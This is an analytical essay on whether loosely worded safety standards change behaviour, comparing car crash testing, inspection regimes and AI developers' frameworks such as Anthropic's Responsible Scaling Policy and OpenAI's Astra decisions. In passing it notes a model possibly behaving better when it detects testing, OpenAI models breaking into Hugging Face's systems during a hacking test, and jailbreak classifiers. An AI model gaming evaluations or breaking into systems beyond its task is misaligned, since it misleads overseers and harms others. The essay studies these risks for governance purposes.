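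Carmakers responded by strengthening the cabin, and within four years had changed the structure of 97 models. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, then crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs rated good on the driver's side. Only one performed well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side. Three were acceptable, two marginal and one poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open.

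With their bumper covers off, only two of the seven vehicles looked different on the two sides. The Subaru Forester did much worse on the passenger's side, probably because its maker had used stronger or thicker material only around the driver. Its two sides looked the same, so an inspector could not have found the weakness by looking.

Calling this gaming would be harsh, because IIHS had encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. Every car has a driver, and many carry no passenger. The tests also don't show that passengers became less safe, because they compare two sides of the same car rather than old cars with new ones. They do suggest that makers design cars for the tests they will face. When IIHS ran the older, 40 percent test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, both did well. Countries that drive on the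 left already ran that test on the other side of the car, so a maker selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in October 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award. In the first batch of 13 midsize cars, ten were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal (IIHS, *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings*, 2017). These cars were newer than the SUVs and in a different class, so the two sets of results are not a clean before-and-after comparison. But many of the cars had improved passenger airbags that appeared to be designed for the new test and for another that the government was considering. By 2023, virtually every car IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

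The driver-side improvements probably saved lives. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The risk was 11 percent lower in acceptable-rated cars and 5 percent lower in marginal-rated ones, though the 5 percent figure was too uncertain to count as a difference. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Better-rated cars may also tend to be newer and have other safety equipment, which could explain part of the result. But the study covered all frontal crashes, and the benefit is probably larger in the kind the test imitates. It gives no estimate for passengers.

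An AI developer might likewise improve only what the test covers. If the test consists of dangerous questions in English, the developer may make the model refuse them reliably and do nothing about the same questions in other languages. The English refusals would still make the model safer, and adding other languages to the test would probably improve safety further.

### When to keep a test secret

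A tester that can't check everything may do better to leave firms unsure about what it will check. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares the problem with deterring speeding drivers. Suppose a road has ten stretches, the police can watch two of them, and the fine is 100. If the police keep their positions secret, speeding on any one stretch carries an expected fine of 20, so a driver who would gain 15 from speeding on a stretch obeys the limit on all ten. If the police announced their positions, the same driver would obey it only on the two they were watching.

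A driver who would gain 30 from speeding will speed everywhere if the positions are secret, because the expected fine is still only 20. Announcing the positions would at least stop this driver from speeding on two stretches. Lazear therefore argues that testers should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning difficult.

An auditor that can check only two of ten kinds of misuse has the same choice. If the penalty is large compared with the cost of safeguards, the auditor should keep secret which two it will check, so that the developer guards against all ten. If the penalty is small, it should name the two most dangerous, so that the developer guards against those. Keeping a weakly enforced standard secret has the same effect as making it extremely vague.

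Jeremy Bentham argued for unpredictable exams in 1830, reasoning that candidates who don't know what will come up have to study the whole subject. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when this holds. In its model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier for them, but the employer does not. If the employer publishes the pay formula, it cannot get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks. Instead, it writes two formulas, each favouring a different task, and picks one at random without telling the worker which.

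A worker who is indifferent to risk considers only the average reward, which is the same for both tasks, and so still does only the easier one. A worker who dislikes risk does some of each to avoid low pay under either formula, but also wants higher pay for bearing the uncertainty. The employer should therefore publish the formula if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the worker is not cautious enough to balance the two, or if the employer has little need for both tasks together.

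Two of these conditions favour secret tests for AI. A developer knows much better than any auditor which safeguards are cheap, and safeguards are most useful together, since an attacker needs only one gap. The condition about risk is more doubtful, because a large, well-funded company may be willing to gamble. An auditor can solve this problem by penalising each failure separately, as the police do in the speeding example. Even a driver indifferent to risk obeys the limit there if the expected fine is high enough.

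An auditor could publish the kinds of harm it will test for but keep the questions hidden. It could draw a fresh 500 questions from a much larger pool for each test instead of reusing a fixed list of 500. Small developers would still know what to work on, and no developer could simply rehearse the answers. But if the auditor sends its questions to a model on the developer's own computers, the developer can record them and train on them before the next test. Outsiders also can't judge whether a test is any good if its questions are hidden, and an auditor friendly to the developer could choose an easy set. Bank supervisors face a similar trade-off over whether to publish the models behind their stress tests.

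New test questions would not help much if a model could detect that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. The effect would be like that of Volkswagen's software, even if the developer did not intend it. Reynaert and Sallee avoided this problem with cars by using records of ordinary driving. The closest equivalent for an AI model is a sample of its real conversations, which users may have good reason to keep private.

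## What AI developers did under their own loosely worded frameworks

Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, judge their own compliance with them and can rewrite them at any time. Carmakers, by contrast, had to pass a test that the EU had chosen. If loosely worded frameworks still change what developers do, much of the pressure must come from inside the companies, where outsiders can rarely see it.

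The fullest inside account is Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted in February 2026 on the day Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he led the revision at Anthropic. He saw decisions that outsiders did not, but he was also defending his own work. The successes he reports support having such a policy, and the failures support loosening it as he did.

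### Jailbreaks, stolen weights and the next thresholds

Anthropic's policy called for stronger safeguards, its third safety level, once its models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. These included resistance to "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to give help it should refuse. Anthropic activated this level in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Its main defence against jailbreaks was a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

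Researchers built the classifiers, but making them work took help from much of the company. Engineers had to fit them into the live product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and worked with the partner companies that also serve Anthropic's models to make sure they ran the same checks. Many of these people had other work and their own ideas about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without something very like the policy, only some of them would have cared about jailbreaks, and the protection would have been weak because so many things had to go right.

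Karnofsky's claim that the policy changed what Anthropic did is believable, since a business has little commercial reason to block its own customers. He is less sure that the result justified the effort. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied under the essay that people could probably still jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of work, which would hardly delay someone building a weapon. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question. If he is right, the policy changed Anthropic's behavior but didn't make anyone much safer.

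The third safety level also required Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft. Karnofsky credits the policy with faster growth in the company's security staff and with limits on how quickly data can leave its systems, which slow the copying of files as large as model weights. But some employees thought the standard required that even a skilled colleague with authorised access to the weights be unable to steal them, while others thought it did not cover such people. Karnofsky considers the strict reading unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic probably met the lenient one even without the new limits.

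The company did more than the lenient reading required, which somewhat supports the idea that uncertainty makes firms cautious. But the extra effort may have been misdirected. Karnofsky worries that the focus on weights led Anthropic to neglect the many small, dull improvements that protect a company against all kinds of attack, which would be an example of the multitask problem arising without any outside test.

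Things went worst with the next capability thresholds, which covered more dangerous weapons abilities and AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. Staff generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached these thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders thought that might well happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He opposed doing either while rivals carried on. The urgency of the earlier work disappeared, and staff could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

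Anthropic itself decided whether its models had crossed the thresholds, and the requirement also gave it a reason to find that they had not. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, although he is hardly a neutral judge. To get a better result, Anthropic would only have had to read its own evidence a little more generously, whereas a carmaker had to tape over the seams of a car.

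### How a public goal puts pressure on staff

Karnofsky attributes most of the policy's effect to fairly ordinary events. The company publishes a goal and its leaders back it, so employees know about it and know that their colleagues do too. Anyone who wants to do something that endangers the goal, such as exempting a large customer from the classifiers, meets objections and may have to argue the case before senior managers. If the company misses the goal anyway, it is publicly embarrassed, its leaders are annoyed, and the staff responsible get worse performance reviews.

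Written reports also make safeguards harder to loosen. When Anthropic switched on its third safety level, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it thought the safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky says that writing it showed the company where its defences were weakest. Afterwards, when colleagues discussed loosening a classifier, somebody often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

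In the deterrence model's terms, a failure here carries a small penalty, but colleagues are very likely to notice it. Karnofsky doubts that the threat of halting development added much, because the old policy never made staff put its goals above everything else. But vagueness can undermine deterrence early on, because employees who disagree about what the goal is, as they did over security, can't all object to the same shortcut.

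Karnofsky also says that these policies get most of their effect from employees who take them seriously, and that a company that made its commitments only to look good would probably drop them as soon as they became burdensome. His account is therefore stronger evidence about Anthropic than about a developer whose staff are indifferent to the risks.

Karnofsky compares the three cases and concludes that a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He says a runner will finish a five-kilometre race faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record. Protecting against jailbreaks turned out to be hard but possible. The security standard was either too easy or out of reach, depending on who read it, and the next thresholds were not close to achievable.

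This is plausible advice for a company that wants to improve, but it gives outsiders less assurance, because only insiders know what the company could achieve, and they can describe a comfortable target as ambitious. A goal set by what is achievable may also leave the risk far too high. Karnofsky accepts this and says that voluntary policies could never have kept the risk low by themselves. He hopes that companies will publish their goals side by side and feel pressure to match the best.

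### What version 3.0 dropped and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research institute GovAI, also found that protecting model weights from state-level attackers had changed from a promise by Anthropic to a recommendation for the whole industry. The new version also drops the requirement that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks.

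Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the classifiers, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It also added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and explain why the company is going ahead. They also cover models used only internally, if those pose significant extra risks. Anthropic requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances, though it has sought some reviews before they were required. The Roadmap lists dated goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" and says they are not hard commitments.

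Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think honesty about that is better than a promise the company would not keep. If Anthropic had retained the promise and then used its escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also value the reports on internal models, which no other frontier developer was producing in a structured way.

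Williams and Freund mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing a dangerous model in breach of a promise to pause would have caused an outcry, and Anthropic will face a smaller one if it instead reports that the risk is unacceptable and defends the release. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest promises that would have placed little burden on the company, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the roadmap's goals or requiring board approval before releasing highly capable models.

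Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people outside Anthropic now have only its judgement to rely on. Under the new policy, he says, Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. He agrees that Anthropic did better to admit the change than to break its word quietly later. Karnofsky complains that people treated the old policy as a binding promise and reacted badly to changes, but Mowshowitz thinks that reaction was what enforced the policy, because a company loses nothing by dropping a voluntary commitment if people stop getting angry about it.

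There is good evidence that people had relied on the stronger reading. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and he quotes a senior employee rebuking a critic for doubting it. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Zvi, says employees used this reading to recruit safety-minded staff and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that many employees had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, but said the aim had been to show that such commitments worked and then get them into law. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, a weak standard helped to displace a stronger one, as critics such as Campos had feared.

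### How the looser goals fared

By October 2026, eight months after the change, several of the roadmap's first goals had reached their deadlines. The outcomes below come from Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive in which the company grades itself.

| Goal | First deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March; no follow-up goal |
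| First phase of a small, highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Checks that training matches the published principles for its Claude models | 1 October 2026 | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
| An internal method of finding jailbreaks that beats outside hunters | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October |

The goal on jailbreaks was the easiest to check, because Anthropic had said how it would measure success. It tested an automated system on eight questions that it had also given to outsiders, with rewards for getting past its classifiers. Across three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. The result shows that Anthropic has become better at finding weaknesses in its defences,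 which is useful even if many remain.

The goal on training was much vaguer. Anthropic had promised to test its arguments about its models' behaviour "thoroughly", and later said it had done so less extensively than it intended. It had also promised to check a sample of training data against its published principles, but stopped doing so routinely after the check found nothing its other reviews had missed. Dropping a check that adds nothing is sensible, and it is the kind of flexibility Karnofsky wanted, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the check added nothing.

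Anthropic can easily move a looser goal, as it did with the secure research environment. Ten days before the deadline, it announced on its website that it would finish four and a half months later, because it preferred to spend the resources on more general security improvements. When it did finish, it had done little on the physical security measures in the original plan. Removing the old promise to pause, by contrast, took Karnofsky a year of work and brought the company a great deal of criticism. But while that promise lasted, it gave staff a reason to understate the risk. The roadmap removes that reason, but its goals are also much easier to abandon. Anthropic dropped the promise before it ever had to pause, so nobody knows whether it would have done so.

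### OpenAI slows down

The clearest case of a threshold changing another company's conduct is OpenAI's handling of its unreleased model Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI tightened its security, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls, and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent.

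Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring required extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of that used by the activity being monitored. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber use.

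Not all of these measures resulted from the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week pause, the most expensive step, as a response to a recent break-in. Other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of their hacking skills. Other measures have a closer link to the threshold. OpenAI was already extending its monitoring to training and tests that involved tools, but it extended the monitoring to every other use of Astra with tools because the model might be at the Critical level. It gave the same reason for applying its strictest security to work on Astra. The threshold therefore seems to have changed what OpenAI did.

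OpenAI acted on a mere possibility, whereas Karnofsky felt pressure at Anthropic to do the opposite. This may be because OpenAI's framework called for safeguards that the company could build in a few weeks, while Anthropic's called for protection that might have taken years. The break-in had also made a relaxed reading of the evidence hard to defend, and a company loses little commercially by announcing that its next model is extraordinarily capable.

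OpenAI had already reacted to a threshold in June 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards and expanded its testing as its models approached the "High" level for biology. Anthropic had activated its own protections against biological weapons a month earlier. The timing is consistent with frameworks causing companies to act, but also with both companies simply noticing that their models were becoming dangerous.

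According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework itself. The company says the new version will cover more of the training process. Even so, like Anthropic, it began revising its standard around the time compliance became burdensome.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Both companies' decisions depended partly on what their competitors might do, and some frameworks make this explicit. Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund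 explain that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did less, whereas under version 3.0 it starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

A clause of this kind may do little harm if only one company has it, but if every company does, a single careless developer can release all the others from their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve frameworks they examined measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could fall across the industry as a result. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors.

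In Version 3.0, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they are better and the cost is similar. This could spread cheap improvements, but it does nothing to spread expensive ones, which competition most discourages companies from making.

### When the developer is the judge

Several developers have had disputes over whether they followed the wording of their frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three of these disputes, all recorded by the Midas Project, a campaign group.

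In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the "High" level for cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, and OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not seem to meet the requirement. It argued that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two critics, Zvi and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear, but no independent body existed to settle the matter before the release. Six months later, under the same framework, OpenAI acted on a mere possibility.

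Google's framework requires new safety evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the earlier model's evaluations still applied, and later said that the company had carried out additional ones. A week after the update, Google released a new model with its own safety documentation, which suggests that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model. Google may have done the tests in time, but users could not know whether it had.

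xAI had a bright line. Its August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI could not dispute the number, so it said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released another model that scored 49 percent, just under the limit. That score might reflect honest improvement or training aimed at the test, and one result can't show which. Either way, a precise number did not bind a company that could decide for itself which models it covered.

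These cases come from a group that looks for violations, so they don't show how often developers keep their promises. They do show vague wording helping a developer when it releases a model. An outside auditor with authority to interpret the framework could have rejected any of the three explanations.

### What the published scores measure

The framework study by Stelling and colleagues instead measures how much the documents promise. Overall scores are low, with a median of 18 percent, but the four areas it covers (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company) differ greatly. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75 percent for governance, where the median is 20 percent, but only 28 percent for analysing risk, where the median is 17 percent.

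Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Immature science doesn't excuse these weak governance scores, because a company can appoint a senior risk officer or involve its internal auditors without a new discovery. Even the highest score on risk analysis was low, which gives more support to Karnofsky's point that nobody yet has mature methods.

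A developer's conduct can still be better or worse than the text of its framework. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. The study also gives credit for having a process without checking its quality, so a company could score well for hiring outside auditors who know nothing about the subject. The scoring favours firm wording too. The highest score, 34 percent, went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the commitments that Karnofsky blames for distorting the company's judgement.

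Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They examined eight promises that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased weights. The promises were too vague to score directly, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from the companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI at 83 percent and Apple, which signed last, at 13 percent.

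Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of them scored zero. Some of those 11 barely develop models, and any company has good reason not to describe its defences in public. The study counted silence as failure, so the low average may reflect a lack of disclosure more than a lack of security. The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, which Wang and colleagues recognise when they recommend that companies report changes they made because of their promises. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety, and might have taken many of the same steps without the promises.

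Comparing companies with and without frameworks might help, but the groups are small and very different. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's index in mid-2026, and the four highest all had frameworks. xAI also had one but came seventh with an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had published no framework, finished above xAI, and the institute attributes their grades largely to Chinese regulation.

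## How well auditors and inspectors use their judgement

An outside auditor might have accepted all three of those explanations, because auditors and inspectors often reach different conclusions from the same facts. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) gives examples from many US agencies. It cites a study of 40 nuclear inspectors in which some detected under 10 percent of violations and others over 60 percent. New York City assigned restaurants to its inspectors at random and failed any restaurant that received 28 penalty points. According to a 2009 audit, some inspectors gave an average of 15 points and others 50, so a restaurant's result depended heavily on which inspector it got.

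### Four decisions in an audit

An auditor who checks whether a developer's bioweapons safeguards are "adequate" has to choose what to examine, what evidence to accept, which faults matter and what verdict to give. Each choice can strengthen or weaken the requirement.

An auditor who is free to choose what to examine can follow up a worried engineer's remark and find a weakness that nobody thought to put on a checklist. But a less curious auditor with the same freedom may see only the systems the developer has prepared for the visit.

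An auditor can accept the developer's own test results as evidence or insist on attacking the model independently. If auditors regularly insist on this, developers have to build safeguards that survive an attack. Developers will put their effort into writing reports if auditors accept a well-written report instead.

An auditor's judgement about which faults matter can also help or hurt. If an audit finds a missing signature and a filter that fails in French, an auditor who concentrates on the filter gives the developer a reason to fix it first. But an auditor who wants to avoid a quarrel can describe the filter's failure as minor.

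Whether an audit has consequences depends on its verdict. An auditor with the power to fail a developer can make it delay a release, but not if the auditor never fails anyone, however good the investigation was.

Small weaknesses at each step of an audit add up. Suppose a developer has a serious flaw, and the auditor has an 80 percent chance of getting each of four steps right in turn: examining the right system, demanding the evidence that would reveal the flaw, treating the flaw as serious, and failing the developer. The chance that the developer fails is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. In the deterrence model, the expected penalty would therefore be less than half of what it would be if the auditor got every step right.

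### Thirty-one standards or a thousand rules

In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared nursing-home inspections in the United States and Australia and found evidence that inspectors applied vague standards more consistently than precise rules.

In the United States, nursing homes complained that broad standards led to arbitrary verdicts, and consumer groups that nobody could enforce them. In response, officials split each broad standard into narrower ones, and later split those. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal requirements. Many states added their own, so most inspectors were checking over a thousand.

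Australia introduced just 31 standards in 1987, after a series of scandals. One called for a "homelike environment" and another for staff to respect residents' dignity. Critics dismissed them as "motherhood statements". The Braithwaites agreed at the time and were rather embarrassed by the standards when they talked to American regulators.

To measure consistency, the researchers sent an experienced nurse into each home alongside the government's team of two or three inspectors. The nurse gathered evidence separately and did not discuss the standards with the team. The nurse and the team then independently rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". Afterwards, they compared ratings and discussed their differences. They could revise their ratings at that point and again after the home responded.

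The study sampled 50 homes in two states. On "homelike environment", which nobody had expected inspectors to rate consistently, the blind ratings matched in 88 percent of homes, and ratings after discussion matched in 94 percent. For the total score across all 31 standards, the blind ratings had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect.

High agreement can be misleading when nearly every home passes. If two inspectors each passed 90 percent of homes at random, both would pass the same home 81 percent of the time. But on 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the homes passed, and the nurse and the team agreed about failures as often as about passes.

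American studies had sent two teams to the same homes and compared the faults they cited.

| Place | Homes | Time between inspections | Agreement on faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Both teams cited 8% of all the faults found |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team repeated 25% of the first team's citations |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of all the faults found |

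In Wisconsin and Tennessee, homes could have fixed some faults between the two teams' visits. That probably isn't the main explanation, because the second team found more faults than the first in both states, and twice as many in Tennessee. But the only American study that had both teams in the home at once, as in Australia, had a much better result than the other two.

The two countries' figures are also not directly comparable, because the Australian ones count agreement on every rating, including passes, while the American ones count only faults. If two inspectors each cite 10 items out of 100 and have 5 in common, they agree on 90 percent of the items but on only a third of the faults either one cited. Since the Australian raters agreed equally well about failures, a fairer comparison would probably still favour Australia, but by a smaller margin.

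### Why the vague standards worked

The Braithwaites and their colleagues watched 103 inspections in the two countries. They concluded that American inspectors could not check a thousand requirements, and that everyone coped in their own way. One inspector said the staff used about 10 percent of the state rules repeatedly and never used most of them. Inspectors usually relied on their professional training to decide that something was wrong, and then looked for a rule to cite. The same problem might produce three citations or none, depending on how hard they looked.

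The team leader then typically ticked "met" for all the remaining rules without reading them. One team thought the food problems looked so serious that it had no time to investigate them properly, so it marked every food requirement as met. A dietician who came two weeks later found that many of them had not been met. The long list of rules was supposed to limit inspectors' discretion, but it left them free to choose which rules to enforce without anyone seeing those choices.

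An Australian inspection team could discuss each of the 31 standards and write down the evidence for and against it. The team would have to explain every rating to the home's managers, so it had to collect more evidence on any standard where it had too little. The standards also directed inspectors to the residents' own views. Inspectors can agree on whether residents like the food even if they never agree on what good food is.

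The homes understood the standards too. About 93 percent of nursing directors had attended a course on them, and when 410 directors rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors 92 percent of the time. This shared understanding makes a vague word much less uncertain for those who must comply with it. Developers and auditors don't yet have a similar understanding of what "adequate" AI safeguards are.

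Discretion also made the Australian system harder to game. If inspectors count how many residents take part in activities, managers can wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. American administrators showed the researchers how they built records to match the inspectors' fixed procedures, and said "paper compliance" would fool most inspectors on most standards. Some evaluators discouraged inspectors from looking further. In a New York study, an inspector who watched a bedsore being treated found the care was inadequate and the sore was getting worse. The evaluators classed this as a departure from the procedure, which required only checking the patient's chart.

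The Braithwaites admit they could be wrong about which system was more consistent, since all the studies were small and had design flaws. They also suspect that inspectors from different Australian states would disagree more than inspectors from the same state. A longer list of rules also gives inspectors more ways to record the same fault differently, which lowers measured agreement. The Braithwaites reply that this is still a defect of the system, because knowing the statistical reason doesn't help a home that inspectors treat inconsistently.

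Detailed rules can make decisions more consistent in other settings. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) cites evidence that such rules reduced differences between judges in criminal sentencing. The number of rules an inspector has to apply in a single visit may therefore matter more than how precise each rule is.

More seriously, inspectors can agree and still be wrong. The Braithwaites compare this to a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, which gives the same wrong measurement every time. American inspectors systematically checked how staff gave out medicines, and often found error rates of 10 percent or more. Australian inspectors consistently missed such errors on their first visits because they didn't look for them. Two AI auditors who read the same polished summary could also agree with each other while missing the same flaw.

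### Letting inspectors choose their targets

Until October 1990, American nursing-home inspectors had to select the residents they examined at random. Some cheated by adding residents who had complained or who looked neglected. The Braithwaites sympathised with this kind of cheating, because an inspector who follows a lead is more likely to find serious neglect. But an inspector who is free to follow leads can also avoid them, so it would be useful to know how well inspectors choose residents when they don't have to choose at random.

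Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, studied how the pollution board in the Indian state of Gujarat used its judgement when inspecting polluting factories. The board had strict limits to enforce and could close a plant, cut off its utilities or force it to install equipment. It had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required, and it chose for itself where to send them.

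*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, from the research centre J-PAL, describes an experiment the researchers ran with the board, covering 960 plants. They randomly chose 481 plants for extra inspections and left the other 479 as they were. Each chosen plant would get at least one visit a year, with a 66 percent chance of another in each of the three remaining quarters. The board's own engineers and scientists made the visits but could not choose which of these plants received the extra ones. The chosen plants got more than twice as many inspections as the other group.

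Compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose itself, which suggests the board already knew roughly where the worst polluters were.

The experiment changed both how many inspections took place and how the board chose plants, so the result alone can't show how much each change mattered. Duflo and colleagues separated the two effects with a model in which the board chooses plants using a rough signal of how much each one pollutes. They estimated that when the board chose, half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

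That threefold advantage depends on the model's assumption that the board was trying to reduce pollution as much as it could. A corrupt board with the same freedom might have sent its inspectors to the plants that paid the largest bribes. But the finding that random visits turned up fewer extreme violators comes from the experiment, not the model, and it suggests the board was choosing fairly well.

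Random checks deter speeding because every driver the police catch pays the fine. A pollution board is unlikely to close a factory that is slightly over the limit, so the plants probably had little to fear from many of the random visits. Discretion is most valuable when a few firms cause much of the harm and the inspector has some idea which ones they are.

The board achieved this despite having poor information about pollution. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Better information would help inspectors choose the right plants, but only if they have discretion over which plants to visit rather than having to visit them at random.

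There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so an AI auditor would have less need to choose which companies to inspect. It would still have to choose among many models, safeguards and teams within each company, and a fixed list of checks would use up time on areas where nobody expects a problem. It should probably pick a few checks at random, though, because if it looks only where it already suspects trouble, it won't find out when its suspicions are out of date.

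The Gujarat inspectors worked for the government. An earlier experiment in the same state found that private auditors whom the plants chose and paid reported much less honestly.

### Pairing up the food inspectors

Restaurant inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle, took part in a trial meant to make their judgements more consistent. Health codes contain vague requirements, such as "adequate spacing" between foods, and inspectors normally interpret them alone. *Physician, Review Thyself!*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, quotes Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme, as saying that inspectors applied the model food code differently even though it was nearly 800 pages long.

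Ho and Elias randomly assigned half of the inspection staff to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, but each scored the violations separately before comparing results. The department used their disagreements to identify the most confusing parts of the code, which it covered in weekly training sessions and written guidance.

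When two inspectors looked at the same conditions, they disagreed 60 percent of the time. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups had carried out alone. The inspectors in the peer-review group detected and scored 17 to 19 percent more violations than the others, and their results appeared to vary less between inspectors. King County has since made peer review standard practice.

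The inspectors became more consistent by becoming stricter. According to an interview with Ho and Elias published by Stanford Law School, the rise in citations came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations. Restaurants could therefore rely less on getting a lenient inspector. Peer review would probably strengthen a vague AI standard in the same way, since a developer that knows some auditors are lenient has less reason to prepare for the strict ones.

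More recorded violations don't necessarily mean safer food, and the trial did not show whether fewer people fell ill. It also covered only one health department for about four months. Ho and Sherman found no other randomised trial of peer review in a government agency, although studies of it among doctors and teachers have generally been favourable.

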